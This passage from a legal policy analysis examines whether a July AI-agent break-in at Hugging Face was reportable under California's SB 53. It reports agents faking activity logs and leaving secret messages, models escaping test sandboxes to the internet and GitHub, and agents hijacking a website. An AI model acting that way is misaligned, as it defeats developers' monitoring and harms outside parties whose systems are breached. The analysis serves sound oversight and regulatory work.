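They were unsure about deception because the public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing or had only used every available means to solve the task. In late August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their investigation. Mission Local reports that they found the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. A developer relies on those logs to monitor its models, so faking them is a fairly plain example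 of deceiving the developer to subvert its monitoring.

Accounts differ on whether the law's exclusion for deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" covers OpenAI's test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena argued that it does not, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability, and "this behavior" means deceiving the developer. Their reading is closer to the text. If the exclusion were read more broadly, developers would rarely have to report deception they discover during testing, which is when they watch models most closely.

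An earlier case from Anthropic shows what the exclusion is for. KQED reports that a researcher challenged an early version of the company's Mythos model to escape from an isolated system and send a message back. Any trickery Mythos used to escape would be behaviour that the test was designed to elicit. But Mythos then found a way to the wider internet. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers that step, even on the narrower reading.

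The last element is "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena thought it the hardest to satisfy, since the break-in injured nobody, cost little and was far smaller than the disasters the law describes. OpenAI's statements support the opposite view, since the company called the incident unprecedented and wrote that it "implies these theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings". The law requires only that the risk has increased, and an incident can reveal a large risk without doing much damage.

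If experts raised their estimate of the annual chance of a billion-dollar attack by an uncontrolled model from 0.5% to 1% after July, one lawyer could call the doubling material and another could reply that half a percentage point isn't. The law doesn't specify a baseline or how large an increase must be to count as material. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer may need to investigate an incident to find out whether it involved deception or showed increased risk, when the purpose of a report is to start an investigation.

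On the evidence available by September, the first two elements seem more likely met than not, and the third could go either way.

### How California and others responded

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He spoke before the METR and Redwood findings and before OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. The office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but the office did not explain which element was missing. If it accepted the broad reading of the exclusion for tests, developers can expect the same answer about the next incident during an evaluation, but if it thought the risk had not increased enough, a worse incident could qualify.

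The timing of a report would also have been a problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's public statement of 21 July came within 15 days of anything it discovered on or after 6 July, but according to Mission Local, the company had detected irregular activity in May. A company that doesn't recognise a critical safety incident can also say that it has not yet discovered one, so the definition affects both whether a deadline applies and when it starts.

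A report to the state would have had to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualified, a "short and plain statement" and whether the model was in internal use, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. The public cannot obtain these reports under California's public records law, and from January 2027 the office will publish only an anonymised annual summary. OpenAI's voluntary statements therefore gave the public more information than the law would have.

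The narrow definition matters more when a company doesn't disclose incidents voluntarily. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar break-ins only after OpenAI's announcement. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May in which agents had hijacked a German website. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover these cases either. The number of other cases is unknown. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

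California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the break-in. If he relies on SB 53, he need not show that it was a critical safety incident. The law also requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and to do what it has described. A case on that basis would again depend on the wording of OpenAI's own documents. Members of Congress have demanded records from OpenAI with little success. OpenAI did notify the EU, whose term "serious incident" is wider in some respects.

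The outside investigation could not replace a regulator's. OpenAI let METR and Redwood study activity from 26 June to 13 July. At the company's request, they agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked or how it had handled the incident. Anyone deciding whether OpenAI had complied with its framework would need to know both.

### OpenAI's request to widen the law

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI had opposed an earlier bill and did not support SB 53 until after Governor Gavin Newsom signed it.

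OpenAI's proposal would require developers to monitor frontier models during training and testing for potential serious incidents. The company described these as behaviour that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. The word "could" would cover near misses, which most of SB 53's current definition leaves out. The proposal also would not require proof of deception.

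The proposal would protect only outsiders' confidential information. It would clearly cover the Hugging Face break-in. The day before that announcement, OpenAI had disclosed another case, in which a model escaped from its test environment and posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. The proposal would not cover that case unless the post exposed somebody else's secrets. It also would not cover a model that deceived its developer without leaving the developer's network, so California would need to keep its existing fourth kind. It would cover the hijacked German website only if the agents could have reached confidential data there.

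Arnold and Llerena would go further. They propose that developers report model theft and loss of control even if nobody is hurt, along with any unexpected event that reveals a security failure or advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking. They argue that a report this short takes little work, so legislators can make the category wide and save narrow categories for heavier duties. They also want an agency to be able to adjust the definition with experience. The risk is that an agency that can widen a definition can usually narrow it too.

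OpenAI made its request in the last days of California's legislative session, and the legislature does not seem to have adopted it. On 18 September, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) reported that the governor had told state agencies to develop safety regulations. Newsom also signed a bill that month to set up a system of independent safety assessments, according to the Manteca Bulletin's *Newsom signs McNerney’s bill to assess potential AI safety risks*. Independent assessors might discover incidents that a company had not reported. Neither measure changes the definition of "critical safety incident", which only the legislature can amend because it is in the statute. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) still listed better reporting of serious incidents to the government among the things California needed to fix.

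### Narrow from the start, or narrowed afterwards

SB 53's definition of an incident was narrow when the legislature passed it. Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and its author, state senator Scott Wiener, then wrote SB 53 as a compromise. SB 53 dropped SB 1047's requirements for outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, and changed its rules on reporting incidents. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the legislature also weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied against it. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident, though he wrote that bill and was running for Congress when he said so.

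SB 53 differs from the European cases of narrowed definitions because California's legislature had the authority to choose the definition, and no binding text ever gave the term a wider meaning. Bauer-Kahan told the hearing it was "no secret" that no frontier company met the thresholds for reporting when the law passed. Similarly, no river dyke met the old Dutch size threshold, but the CJEU could limit that threshold because Dutch law had to comply with an EU directive. SB 53 is not subject to a higher text of that kind. The comparison is also imperfect because a threshold for disasters should be hard to reach in an ordinary year.

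The disputed readings are different because each would narrow an existing text. If the Office of Emergency Services treated every test as an "evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", it would exclude incidents that the legislature had included. OpenAI's condition about autonomy would also narrow its framework, unless OpenAI is right that the condition was always part of the meaning.

| Decision | Where the narrow meaning comes from | Who could correct it |
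|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 was not a "frontier model" | The company's reading of an undefined word | The company |
| GPT-5.3-Codex did not need misalignment protections | A condition that the company stated with the release | The attorney general or a court, if SB 53 makes that text binding |
| The July prototype received no published rating | The company's silence | The company |
| The July incident was not reportable for lack of harm | The statute | The legislature |
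| The July incident was not reportable because it happened in a test | An interpretation of the statute | The office itself, or a court |

A court that rejects a narrow reading normally applies the correct one to the case before it, so a developer might still be held responsible for failing to report an incident. An amendment normally applies only to later events, so OpenAI's proposal would probably not have required a report on what happened in July, even if the legislature had adopted it in August.

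Arnold and Llerena note that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define "critical safety incident" in the same words as SB 53. This makes compliance simpler for developers but leaves the same gap in all three states. No court has the CJEU's power to give a shared state-law term one meaning, so each state's courts would interpret the words themselves. A broad ruling in one state could persuade judges elsewhere but would not bind them. If California alone amended its definition, a break-in like the one in July could be reportable there but not in New York or Illinois.
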